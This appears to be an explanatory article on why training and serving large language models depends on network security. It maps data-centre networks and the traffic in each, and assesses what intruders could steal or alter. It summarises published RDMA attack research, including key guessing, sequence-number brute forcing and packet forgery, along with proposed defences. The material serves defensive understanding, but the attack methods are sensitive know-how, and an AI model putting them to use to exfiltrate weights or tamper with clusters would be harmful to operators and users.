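# Why Training and Running Large Language Models Depends on Network Security

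## What does a language model need a network for, and who could attack it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, fragments that in English average about three quarters of a word, and computes which token is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The largest models do not fit on a single chip, so companies train and run them on many chips, and the numbers that make up the model, its intermediate results and users' conversations all cross networks. Network security keeps people from reading, changing or stopping traffic that is not theirs. It matters more than usual here because the traffic includes the model, which is the company's product.

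### What the machines exchange

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a full copy of them can run the model, given enough computing power and a rough knowledge of its design. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement (2026), which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, describes what happens in each step. The model processes a batch of text, typically one to ten million tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program measures the error, then works backwards through the model to calculate how a slight change in each weight would change the error. The result, called the gradient, contains one number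 per weight, so it is about as large as the model. The program uses the gradient to adjust the weights, then starts on the next batch.

Activations are the intermediate values a model computes between input and prediction. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer passes an updated list to the next. In GPT-2, the small and now very old model that Avesani and colleagues use as their example, each list has 768 numbers, so for a passage of 1,024 tokens, each layer passes about 1.5 megabytes of activations to the next. Activations carry information about the text because the model computes them from it.

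The KV cache stores keys and values, which are intermediate results of the model's calculation, for tokens the model has already processed. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every token it adds. The cache grows as the conversation gets longer.

### Why one chip is not enough

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights would fill almost five of these GPUs, leaving hardly any room for users' KV caches. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, according to its model card, but the selection changes from token to token, so all the parameters have to stay accessible. Kimi recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them.

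Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the machines have to hold gradients, activations and the training program's own records as well as the weights. Avesani and colleagues say the total is often four to ten times the size of the model. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so training it needs about 0.8 to 2 terabytes. If the same rule holds for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, training it needs 22 to 56 terabytes, which is more than the 20.7 terabytes in a full rack of 72 Rubin GPUs.

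Time also limits training on a single chip. Avesani and colleagues trained GPT-2 on one NVIDIA card with 48 gigabytes of memory, which processed about 105,000 tokens a second. If speed falls in proportion to model size, as they assume, a model ten times larger, with 1.3 billion parameters, would process around 10,000 tokens a second and need more than three years to get through a trillion tokens. This is a crude estimate, and newer chips are much faster, but a model of that size is tiny by current standards.

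Developers therefore divide the work among many chips. Groups of chips can each hold a copy of the model and process different text, or each chip can take some of the layers or a slice of every layer. Large training runs combine these methods. All of them require the chips to exchange gradients or activations throughout the run, and the volume of data can make the network the bottleneck.

### The networks, from nearest to farthest

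*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a draft publication (SP 800-239) that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment in July 2026. It splits an AI data centre into four zones, following NIST's earlier guidance on supercomputers. The computing zone contains the accelerators, the storage zone keeps training data and saved models, the access zone connects to the outside world, and the management zone holds the systems administrators use to configure and monitor everything else. The draft leaves the building, the power supply and the cooling to other work.

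Six networks run within these zones, between them or out of the data centre.

| Network | What it joins | Main traffic | NIST zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up (such as NVLink) | Accelerators in one server or rack | Activations, gradients | Computing |
| Scale-out (InfiniBand, specialised Ethernet) | Servers and racks in one data centre | Gradients, activations, weights | Computing |
| Storage | Servers and disks | Training data, saved copies of the weights | Storage, with links to computing and access |
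| Management | Administrators and each server's control processor | Commands, firmware, logs | Management |
| Links between data centres | Whole sites | Gradients, weights, user data | Outside the four zones |
| Public interface | Users and the data centre | Prompts, answers, outside data | Access |

The scale-up network is by far the fastest. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes a second for each Rubin GPU on NVLink, compared with 0.45 for its share of the scale-out network. Much of the scale-out traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's processor or operating system. This saves time but bypasses the operating system, where many security checks run.

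A training run saves the model's weights at intervals in case it has to resume after a failure, so complete copies of an unreleased model regularly cross the storage network.

The management network carries little data, but administrators use it to control the servers. Servers in these data centres contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that works independently of the server's operating system and lets administrators remotely restart the machine, install firmware and control how it boots. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked credentials and interfaces insecure enough to give full remote access. An attacker who takes over the controller can change the server's software at a level below the operating system's defences.

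Training can now span several data centres, because a single site can run out of space, power or cooling. Microsoft, for instance, connects sites with dedicated fibre-optic cable so that they can work on one model. Guo and Tomlinson warn that joining sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept the traffic or insert themselves into it. Dedicated fibre presumably reduces that exposure, though a cable between cities is harder to guard than one inside a locked data centre.

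The public interface has two main entry points. The AI gateway receives users' requests, filters them and routes them to servers that run the model. Data transfer nodes move large datasets in and out. A developer that sells access to a model cannot close the gateway. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, observed that commercial models must be available online and that this limits how far anyone can isolate them.

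### Three harms

The damage an attacker can do through a network comes down to loss of secrecy, alteration and interruption. (Security textbooks call the properties at stake confidentiality, integrity and availability.)

Loss of secrecy covers both espionage, in which a spy reads material such as users' conversations or the developer's research, and theft, in which someone takes a working copy of the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while someone who has stolen the weights pays only to run them. Terabytes of weights take time to move, which gives defenders a chance to detect the transfer. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that a valuable technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation,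 so network defences can protect the weights much better than the ideas behind them.

Alteration means changing data in transit, such as a gradient, a batch of training text, a command to a server, or an answer to a user. Its most direct result is disruption, such as a spoiled training run or a model that misbehaves. It can also help an attacker steal the weights, since an altered command or piece of software may give access to them. Tampering may be hard to tell from an accident. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces a wrong result without any error message. A few wrong numbers in a gradient could look much the same whether a faulty chip or an intruder caused them.

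The simplest way to disrupt a language model is to interrupt its training or the service that runs it. Training is fragile even without an attack. Hardware in the biggest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and the loss of one server can halt a run that takes weeks. Operators have had to build ways to recover from such failures, which should also reduce the damage from an attack. An attacker can also flood a public service with requests that each require an unusual amount of computation.

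### Where an attacker can stand

Which of these harms an attacker can cause depends heavily on which networks they can reach. It also depends on their resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade attackers from a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion. But an amateur who finds an open management network could do more damage than a well-funded gang that never gets past the gateway. Attackers also move between networks, and real campaigns usually combine several techniques, so the positions below are often stages of one attack.

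An ordinary customer can reach only the public interface, where they send prompts and read the answers. They can't see the machines behind the gateway, but they can still train a rival model on the answers (distillation) or send requests that tie up the service. To get any deeper, they need a flaw in the software that handles their requests.

A passive observer is somewhere between the user and the data centre, perhaps on the same Wi-Fi network or at an internet provider. The observer can see but not change the public interface's traffic, and has no access to the networks inside the data centre. TLS, the standard encryption between a user's device and an internet service, hides the words of the conversation but not the size and timing of the packets. These form a side channel, which is information that leaks through the by-products of a system.

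Cloud companies often rent one cluster to many customers, and sometimes divide a single accelerator among them. Unless a developer has a cluster to itself, other tenants have machines on the same scale-out and storage networks, and may share scale-up links if the operator places two customers in one server or rack. Proper separation should stop a tenant from addressing another's machines, but sharing the cluster still carries risks. Guo and Tomlinson mention data that an earlier job left in an accelerator's memory, side channels, and escapes from the virtual machine that is supposed to contain each tenant.

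An intruder who has broken into one server, through a software flaw or a stolen password, can use whatever connections that server has. An accelerator server connects to its scale-up links, the scale-out network and the storage it reads from, but the intruder can't reach the management network without also taking over the server's controller. On a gateway server, the intruder can reach users' requests instead. A firewall at the edge of the data centre does little to stop someone already inside. This problem is worse for AI than for most computing because, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, training clusters shift the security problem from traffic that crosses the perimeter to a very large volume of traffic inside it.

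An insider already has authorised access, and how far it extends depends on the job. A researcher can typically use the computing and storage networks, while an administrator with access to the management network can use it to reach nearly every machine in the building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put insiders in the same class as organised cybercriminals, arguing that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Guo and Tomlinson now count AI agents as insiders too, because agents act autonomously within the data centre.

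A state can also gain access to cables and equipment. The best-known precedent dates from 2013, when the Washington Post reported that American and British intelligence agencies had tapped the private fibre links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. The report drew on documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*. The digital-rights group EFF explained that the taps were so productive because the companies encrypted users' data on the public internet but probably not on their own links, which they thought were secure. One leaked document, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013), gave a total of more than 181 million new records in 30 days. US officials would neither confirm nor deny the programme,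 and Google said that it had not known of the interception and was extending encryption to more of its links. The data were emails and other user records, but unencrypted model weights on such a link would be just as exposed. RAND lists capturing weights in transit as one possible use of a wiretap.

A state can get into a network by tampering with its equipment instead of its cables. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2015 report that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network devices on their way to Syria's state telecommunications company, planted malicious software in them and sent them on. Doing the same to servers or switches bound for an AI data centre could give a state access to any of the six networks, including scale-up links that never leave the rack.

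## What crosses the wires when a model is trained and served?

What an attacker gains at any point in the network depends on the data passing through it, which depends on how the operator has divided the model among the machines. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each has 140 gigabytes of weights. It might have 80 layers and represent each token as a list of 8,192 numbers.

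### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes different text. The replicas begin each step with identical weights but calculate different gradients. To keep their weights identical, they add the gradients together before updating. They do this with an all-reduce, a collective operation (an exchange among many accelerators at once) that sums a set of numbers and gives every participant the total.

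The replicas exchange gradients once per update, and each gradient is as large as the model, here 140 gigabytes. If each of eight replicas sent its whole gradient to the other seven, it would send 980 gigabytes. Avesani and colleagues explain the ring all-reduce, a method that sends much less data.

Call the size of the gradient M and the number of replicas p. The replicas form a ring in which each one sends data only to the next, and each cuts its gradient into p chunks of size M/p. In the first phase, every replica sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that chunk and sends the sum on. After p − 1 rounds, each replica has one finished chunk that includes everyone's contribution. In the second phase the finished chunks travel round the ring, and after another p − 1 rounds every replica has all of them. Each replica has then sent 2(p − 1) chunks of size M/p, so the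 amount it sends is:

2(p − 1)/p × M

With eight replicas and a 140-gigabyte gradient, each chunk is 17.5 gigabytes. Every replica sends 14 chunks, or 245 gigabytes, per update, and the whole ring sends 1,960 gigabytes. Adding replicas adds rounds but barely changes the amount each one sends, which always stays below 280 gigabytes, twice the gradient's size. When the payload is small, the delay in starting each round matters more than the volume, so arranging the replicas as a tree is faster because it moves the same total in 6 rounds instead of 14.

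A software library usually makes this choice. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls NVIDIA's NCCL the de facto standard and describes a modified version running on clusters of up to 24,000 GPUs. NCCL detects how the GPUs are connected and builds rings or trees over those links. Within a server, it copies data over NVLink or the slower, general-purpose PCIe connections. Between servers, the network card typically reads the data straight from GPU memory and sends it by RDMA.

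Gradients mostly cross the scale-out network. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, in which each server has eight GPUs and eight InfiniBand ports. Together, a server's ports can send 400 gigabytes a second. If each replica occupied one such server, sending 245 gigabytes would take at least 0.6 seconds. The exchange slows training much more when links are slow. When Avesani and colleagues trained GPT-2 over 10-gigabit links, synchronisation took 15% of each step with two GPUs and 24.5% with seven.

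An eavesdropper on the connection between two neighbours in the ring would see seven of the eight finished chunks in the second phase. In the first phase, they would see the remaining chunk, complete except for one replica's contribution. Tapping one connection therefore yields nearly the whole gradient, although if eight cables split the traffic, each carries only about an eighth of it. The gradient describes changes to the model and does not contain the weights, but someone who had already stolen a saved copy of the training state could in principle apply each later gradient to keep the copy up to date.

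Tampering has different effects in the two phases. If an attacker alters a chunk in the first phase, the error enters the total that every replica receives. The replicas all apply the same wrong update, so comparing them afterwards would not reveal the tampering. If the attacker alters a chunk in the second phase, the error reaches only the replicas further round the ring, so comparing the replicas would show that they no longer match.

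### Sharding and less frequent synchronisation

Keeping full copies of everything on every worker uses a lot of memory, so many training programs split, or shard, some of it among the workers. In the most thorough version, known as ZeRO-3 or fully sharded data parallelism, each worker permanently stores only a fraction of the weights. The workers gather the missing weights before the forward calculation, gather them again before the backward one, then sum the gradients and divide the results among themselves. Each of these three exchanges moves half as much data as an all-reduce, or 122.5 gigabytes in the example, so the total is 367.5 gigabytes per worker, 1.5 times that of an all-reduce.

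For security, the contents matter more than the extra volume. Two-thirds of that traffic is the model's weights, so they cross the network throughout training, not only when the program saves a copy. Milder versions of sharding keep the total at about 245 gigabytes but still send the weights, because each worker updates its own share of the model and the second half of the exchange distributes the new weights instead of the summed gradient.

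Synchronising less often cuts the traffic. A program commonly does this by processing several small batches and adding up their gradients locally before each exchange. In the GPT-2 example of Avesani and colleagues, each of eight GPUs processes two batches of 32,768 tokens per update. More drastically, each replica can make many updates on its own, then exchange only the overall change in its weights, called a pseudo-gradient. If the 70-billion-parameter replicas did this every 100 updates, the average traffic would fall from 245 gigabytes to 2.45 per update. Each exchange would still be a burst of 245 gigabytes unless the program compressed it. The replicas' weights would also drift apart between exchanges, so the training would not be quite the same as when they synchronise at every update. The saving matters most when the replicas are in different places.

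The volume of data also depends on numerical precision. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives 128 gigabytes for the gradients of a model with only 32 billion parameters, because it counts four bytes per number instead of two.

### Pipeline and tensor parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator or server a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage sends its activations to the next, and the corresponding gradients return by the same route during the backward pass. In the example, a passage of 8,192 tokens produces 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 134 megabytes, of activations at each boundary between stages, and the same volume of gradients comes back. Operators usually split the batch into smaller pieces so that all the stages can work at once, which changes the timing of the transfers but not their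 total size.

Pipeline stages send data only from one stage to the next, and these transfers are small compared with the gradients of a large model. The stages can therefore sit in different servers and communicate over the scale-out network.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer, so each accelerator holds a slice of every layer and none can finish a layer alone. The accelerators typically combine their partial results with two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 320 all-reduces per passage, each with a 134-megabyte payload. By the ring formula, each of eight accelerators sends 75 gigabytes per passage.

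Suppose eight replicas, each running on eight accelerators, share a batch of about 4 million tokens. Each accelerator then sends 4.8 terabytes of activations and about 31 gigabytes of gradients per update. At full speed, the activations would take roughly 5 seconds over the NVLink connections in Lablup's servers and 96 seconds over one InfiniBand port. Operators therefore normally keep tensor parallelism on the scale-up network, within a server or rack. Transfers also have to start quickly. Even for GPT-2, Avesani and colleagues calculate that the accelerators would begin a new all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass.

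The largest flow in training thus travels the shortest distance. It is also hard to observe, because capturing traffic on proprietary links such as NVLink takes specialised hardware, whereas standard packet-capture software can often record traffic on Ethernet-based RDMA. An eavesdropper on either network would get activations, which carry information about the training text but contain no weights.

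### Routing tokens among experts

Many large models are mixtures of experts. A layer in these models has many small blocks of calculation, called experts, instead of one large one, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. This is why Kimi K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Operators spread the experts over many accelerators, so a token's activations often have to travel to another accelerator and back.

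This exchange is called an all-to-all, because every accelerator may have tokens for every other. If the router chooses K experts per token and the load is even, each of p accelerators with local activations of size M sends about K(p − 1)/p × M in each direction. For 50 megabytes of activations, eight accelerators and one expert per token, Avesani and colleagues calculate that each accelerator sends 43.75 megabytes to the experts and the same amount back. The backward calculation repeats both transfers, bringing the total to 175 megabytes per layer. A model that chose eight experts per token would send eight times as much.

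Developers reduce this traffic by sending the numbers at lower precision. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, sends tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format and returns the results in 16 bits, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). That saves about a quarter of the traffic compared with using 16 bits both ways.

Expert traffic can use either network inside the data centre. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in which the experts for each copy of the model that generated text were spread over four servers. If the load is even, three-quarters of the experts chosen for a token in that setup are on another server. The amount of traffic on each link also depends on the text, because different tokens go to different experts. In principle, traffic volume could therefore be a side channel that reveals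 something about the text even if the operator encrypted the contents.

### Following one user's request

A user's prompt arrives at the gateway over TLS. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a small working example in which researchers at partner institutions send requests with an access key. The gateway meters the requests and routes them to separate servers that keep the models loaded. A gateway that filters prompts has to handle them unencrypted.

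The serving machines first process the whole prompt at once, filling the KV cache, and then generate the reply one token at a time. Processing the prompt mainly requires fast arithmetic, while generation mainly requires fast access to memory. If the same accelerators do both, a long prompt can delay other users' replies. Large services therefore often run the two phases on separate machines. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, calls this the standard architecture for serving at scale.

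Separating the phases means sending the KV cache across the network for each request. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, give a formula for its size. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value, which the model divides into parts called heads. A model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, needs:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

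The cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 10.7 gigabytes for a prompt of 32,768 tokens. The prompt itself would be around 150 kilobytes of English text, so the cache is about 70,000 times larger. Sending the cache over a 400-gigabit link would take at least 0.2 seconds. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, Lin and colleagues calculate a cache of 48 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, enough to fill the same link for 0.96 seconds.

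Some systems send the cache layer by layer while still processing the prompt, while others wait until the end, which delays the first word of the reply. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), Moonshot's Mooncake and DeepSeek's system send the full cache to a machine chosen by load on every turn of a conversation. If a coding agent makes dozens of calls in one session, much the same data could cross the network dozens of times. Operators also keep caches in shared memory or remote storage for reuse. Fetching a 23.5-gigabyte cache takes more than half a second even on a 400-gigabit network, according to *Lynx* (2026).

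Separating the phases only helps if the network is fast enough. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested separation on a single server with no fast path for moving the cache between accelerators, and it was slower than keeping the phases together for both long and short prompts. A small operator may therefore keep the phases together and have no cache traffic between them.

Newer model designs produce less cache data, so caches can be sent further. Some models use full attention in only a few layers, and only those layers produce a cache that keeps growing with the text. At 32,000 tokens, one server running the conventional MiniMax-M2.5 produces about 60 gigabits of cache a second, while MiMo-V2-Flash, a larger model with the newer design, produces less than 5. *Prefill-as-a-Service* analyses a case in which one cluster processes long prompts and sends the caches to another over ordinary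 Ethernet. The average load is 13 gigabits a second on a 100-gigabit connection. Sending caches this way also takes users' data out of the guarded network inside a data centre.

A stolen cache should be treated much like a stolen conversation. In a standard model, a token's entries in the first layer depend only on that token and its position, so anyone with the model's weights could in principle recover the text by comparing those entries with the ones each token in the vocabulary would produce. If the weights are public, that includes almost anyone. Someone who altered the cache in transit could change the model's record of the earlier conversation, and so its answer.

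Generation produces more internal traffic. If the 70-billion-parameter model runs with tensor parallelism, the accelerators perform 160 all-reduces per token, each on about 16 kilobytes of activations per conversation. The user receives a few bytes of text per token, plus protocol overhead, usually streamed as the model produces each token.

### Loading the weights and saving checkpoints

Once a serving machine has loaded a language model, it can answer ordinary requests without fetching the weights again. The weights cross the network mainly when the operator starts a service, adds capacity or replaces a failed machine. Services that unload idle models to save memory also have to reload them when they are needed. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the recommendation systems for ByteDance's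 apps, including TikTok, fetch the parameters they need over the network for each request.

The first copy of a model normally loads from storage. The files for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, take up 805 gigabytes (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *FlashBoot*). Further copies can come from a neighbouring server that already has the model. Zhu and colleagues copied the model to eight more servers in the same rack over NVLink in about 0.32 seconds. Their software gives a GPU in another server a 64-byte handle, which lets it map the first GPU's share of the weights directly into its own address space. This helps a service that suddenly needs more capacity, but a thief inside the rack who obtained the handles and had somewhere to put the weights could copy the model just as quickly.

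Training programs send data the other way when they save a checkpoint, a full copy of the training state. Lablup recorded 523 checkpoints in 55 days while its cluster trained a 102-billion-parameter model. They were about 2.2 hours apart for most of the run. Each checkpoint was 1,295 gigabytes. The weights would take up about 204 gigabytes at two bytes each. Much of the rest is the training program's own records, which someone would need to resume training properly.

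Lablup's cluster has physically separate networks for computing, storage and management, so an intruder who could see only the InfiniBand links would miss the checkpoints. An intruder on the storage network could easily spot them, because after about the first 25 minutes of a session, reads from storage fell almost to zero and the checkpoints appeared as regular spikes in writing. When a run restarted, reads reached around 230 gigabytes a second across the cluster as the servers loaded checkpoints and training text.

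### Sending new weights during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes late in training, sends the weights between machines far more often. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers generally generate the attempts on one set of machines and train on another, so the attempts and scores go to the training machines and the updated weights go back. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that the weights typically account for more data than the attempts and scores.

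One copy of Kimi K2's weights takes up 2.05 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Jiang and colleagues used eight groups of generating servers in their test, each with its own copy, so every update delivered about 16.4 terabytes. They found that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of total running time waiting for weight transfers. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) sends new weights directly from the trainers' GPUs to the GPUs running each generating copy. The generators then clear their KV caches so that no calculation mixes two versions of the model.

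Most weights barely change in one update, and many of the changes disappear when the weights are rounded to a low-precision format. Sending only the weights that still differ after rounding therefore greatly reduces the data sent, without losing any information. *SparseRL-Sync* reports sending 32 to 54 times less data, or up to about 100 times less with compression. Cursor did the same with Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters, and the changes compressed to a few gigabytes per step. Cursor uploaded them to a shared folder on Amazon's S3 cloud storage, and clusters in the United States and Europe, run by its partner Fireworks AI, downloaded them and rebuilt the weights.

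These small updates are useless to a thief with no copy of the model, but one with a full copy and access to the folder could stay current by downloading a few gigabytes at a time, which is much less conspicuous than downloading two terabytes. Someone who can write to the folder might also alter the model that generates the attempts. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) also passes changes between clusters through shared storage, and its receiving software checks that each update follows from the version it already has. This catches missing or misplaced updates, but stopping forgery also requires verifying who wrote the file, for example with a digital signature.

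### What each flow would give an attacker

The whole model crosses the network when a server loads it, when a training program saves a checkpoint and when reinforcement learning sends out a full set of new weights. Sharded training also sends every weight, repeatedly, but an eavesdropper would have to collect the pieces and work out how they fit together. A checkpoint can also be split among servers, as in Lablup's cluster, where each server wrote only about 20 of the 1,295 gigabytes. A tap on one server's cable would catch only that small fragment. All the pieces arrive at the storage system, which makes it a much better place to steal the model.

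Gradients and compressed updates contain only changes to the weights. Activations, KV caches and conversations can expose users' text or training data, but they contain no weights.

| Flow | Main network | Example size | Weights it contains | Gain from reading | Gain from altering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Scale-out | 245 GB sent per replica per update (70 billion parameters, 8 replicas) | Changes only | Keep an already stolen training state current | Spoil the update for every replica |
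| Weights in fully sharded training | Scale-out | 245 GB sent per worker per update, plus 122.5 GB of gradients | All, in pieces | Reassemble the model | Corrupt calculations and the resulting gradients |
| Pipeline activations | Scale-out | 134 MB each way per 8,192-token passage | None | Information about the text | Wrong results in later layers |
| Tensor-parallel activations | Scale-up | 75 GB sent per accelerator per passage | None | Information about the text | Wrong results throughout the model |
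| Tokens sent to experts | Scale-up and scale-out | 175 MB sent per accelerator per layer (GPT-2-sized example) | None | Information about the text | Wrong results for particular tokens |
| Prompts and replies | Public interface | About 150 KB for a 32,768-token prompt | None | The conversation, and answers for training a rival model | Change the question or the answer |
| KV cache | Scale-out, sometimes storage or links between data centres | 10.7 GB for 32,768 tokens | None | Recover the conversation, given the model's weights | Change the model's answer |
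| Loading weights | Storage or scale-up | 805 GB (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | All | A working model | Serve users a modified model |
| Checkpoints | Storage | 1,295 GB (102 billion parameters) | All | The model and the means to continue training it | Spoil or modify a resumed run |
| Full weights in reinforcement learning | Scale-out | 2.05 TB per copy (Kimi K2) | All | The newest version of the model | Change the attempts it learns from |
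| Compressed weight changes | Storage or links between data centres | A few GB per step (Composer 2) | Changes only | Keep a stolen copy current | Change the attempts it learns from |

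## Can an intruder in the cluster read or alter the traffic between machines?

Gradients, weights and KV caches mostly travel between servers by RDMA, which lets one server access another's memory directly. An intruder who takes over a server in the cluster, or rents one, may be able to misuse that access without tapping a cable. Researchers have done this with real network cards, but apparently not in a real language-model training run.

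### How RDMA works

On an ordinary network, the receiving machine's operating system applies the firewall's rules to every message, works out which program the message is for and copies it into that program's memory. With RDMA, the network card does this work without involving the operating system.

A program registers a region of its memory with its network card, which issues a remote key, or rkey, a number that grants access to that region. The program sends the rkey and the region's address to its partner, which includes both in every request to read or write there. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who has the rkey and the address can use the region without further authentication.

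The two programs also need a connection. At each end is a queue pair, one queue for sending and one for receiving, which the card identifies by a number. Every packet carries the number of the queue pair it is going to and a sequence number that rises by one each time. Xing, Hsu and colleagues, in *Bedrock*, describe what the card checks when a packet arrives:

1. The checksum matches the packet's contents.
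2. The destination queue pair exists.
3. The sequence number is the next one due.
4. For a read or write, the rkey is valid and the address lies inside the registered region.

If a packet fails, the card drops it without notifying the program. If it passes, the card carries out the request.

These checks catch mistakes but are weak protection against an attacker. The packets are unencrypted, so anyone who can see them can read their queue pair and sequence numbers. The checksum formula is public, so a forger can calculate a correct checksum. An attacker who can't see the traffic has to guess the numbers, but each has only 24 bits, or 16.8 million possible values, and a fast network card can send that many packets in seconds.

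RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system, including its firewall and logs. The program that owns the memory isn't notified of a remote read or write, so a theft leaves no trace in the server's ordinary records. Packet-capture software could reveal it, but that software usually needs administrator rights, and RDMA cards block it by default. In practice, operators have to monitor this traffic in the network cards or the switches.

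### Three studies of RDMA's weaknesses

Tsai and Zhang (2019), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, examined whether the keys are hard to guess. They considered an attacker who uses the same cloud storage service as the victim but has no access to the victim's machine or the server. They recorded the keys for 5,000 memory regions on each of three generations of cards from Mellanox, which NVIDIA has since bought. The keys followed an obvious pattern on all three, and the first 500 went up in order. An attacker who also guessed the address could read or overwrite another customer's data, but Tsai and Zhang left building such an attack to future work. They also found that the cards responded faster when they had recently handled the same memory, a side channel that could reveal what other customers were doing.

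Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues built working attacks in *ReDMArk* (2021). They considered four kinds of attacker: an ordinary user of another machine, an administrator of another machine, someone who controls the network, and malware on one of the victim's machines. Taranov and Rothenberger list ten weaknesses and six attacks alongside their published code.

In one of these attacks, an ordinary user connects legitimately to a server, then gains access to another client's memory region by guessing its rkey. A server can prevent this by putting its clients in separate protection domains, which limit each connection to particular regions, but many open-source programs put all clients in the same one. An administrator of another machine can also forge packets that appear to come from the victim, which requires the right sequence number as well as the rkey. According to Xing and colleagues,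 trying every possible sequence number took 10 seconds on Mellanox cards and 23 seconds on Broadcom cards. One or two machines could also slow other clients' reads by a factor of eight to ten by flooding the server's card with requests.

In *NeVerMore*, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker doesn't always need administrator rights. Their attacker is an ordinary user of a server at one end of the victim's connection, so attacker and victim share a network card. RDMA packets identify the destination queue pair but not the sending one, and the cards let two programs create connections to the same destination. The attacker can therefore make a near-copy of the victim's connection, and the machine at the other end can't tell packets from the two apart.

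The attack worked on Ethernet and on InfiniBand, where people had thought forgery impossible. It worked even with IPsec, a standard for encrypting traffic between machines, because both users' packets went through the same encrypted channel. Trying every sequence number took 1.6 seconds. Taranov and colleagues examined 31 cards of five Mellanox and Broadcom models, and all numbered their queue pairs in order from a low starting point.

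An attacker on a different machine still needed administrator rights there and the victim's network address. On Ethernet, an administrator can assign that address to their own network card. On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager assigns addresses, but Taranov and colleagues could always override its assignment for a few seconds, long enough to send forged packets.

Researchers tried the attacks on software that lets servers use remote disks over RDMA. A user with no right to write to a disk could overwrite blocks on it. In another test, the attacker sent a machine false data without changing the disk's contents. The forged packet arrived first, so the receiving network card treated the genuine one as a duplicate and dropped it. An attacker with administrator rights could also send forged congestion warnings, which cut one connection's speed from 2,713 megabytes per second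 to 0.04.

Forged packets are more useful for writing data than for reading it, because the reply goes to the genuine connection. To read data, an attacker must either have a legitimate connection to the target and guess a key, or control a switch or tap a cable. Switches normally deliver packets only to the machine they are addressed to, so taking over one server doesn't reveal its neighbours' traffic.

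For AI clusters, the attack from another machine is the more worrying of the two. An ordinary user can't share the victim's network card if the victim has the whole server, as is usual for large models. An intruder with administrator rights on one server is much more plausible. The disk attacks are also relevant, because some AI storage uses RDMA. Zhu and colleagues report that DeepSeek's file system, 3FS, lets training machines read and write remote disks this way. Taranov and colleagues attacked different software, so their methods might not work on 3FS unchanged.

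### What has changed since

An internet standards document from 2005 required RDMA to be able to work with security standards such as IPsec and TLS. In *sRDMA* (2020), Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues pointed out that IPsec did not support RDMA, and proposed a secure version in which the network card authenticates and encrypts packets.

When *NeVerMore* was published, some Mellanox cards could already protect RDMA on Ethernet with IPsec. IPsec stopped every attack that Taranov and colleagues made from another machine, except forged disconnect requests. It did not stop forgery by another user of the same card, and it was not available for InfiniBand.

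Taranov and colleagues reported the weaknesses to Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the group responsible for the remote-disk standard before publishing. Some of the weaknesses have simple remedies. For instance, Linux can already limit how many RDMA connections each user opens, although few administrators knew about the feature. To stop forgery by users who share a card, the researchers recommended adding the sender's queue pair number to every packet, which would require changing the protocol.

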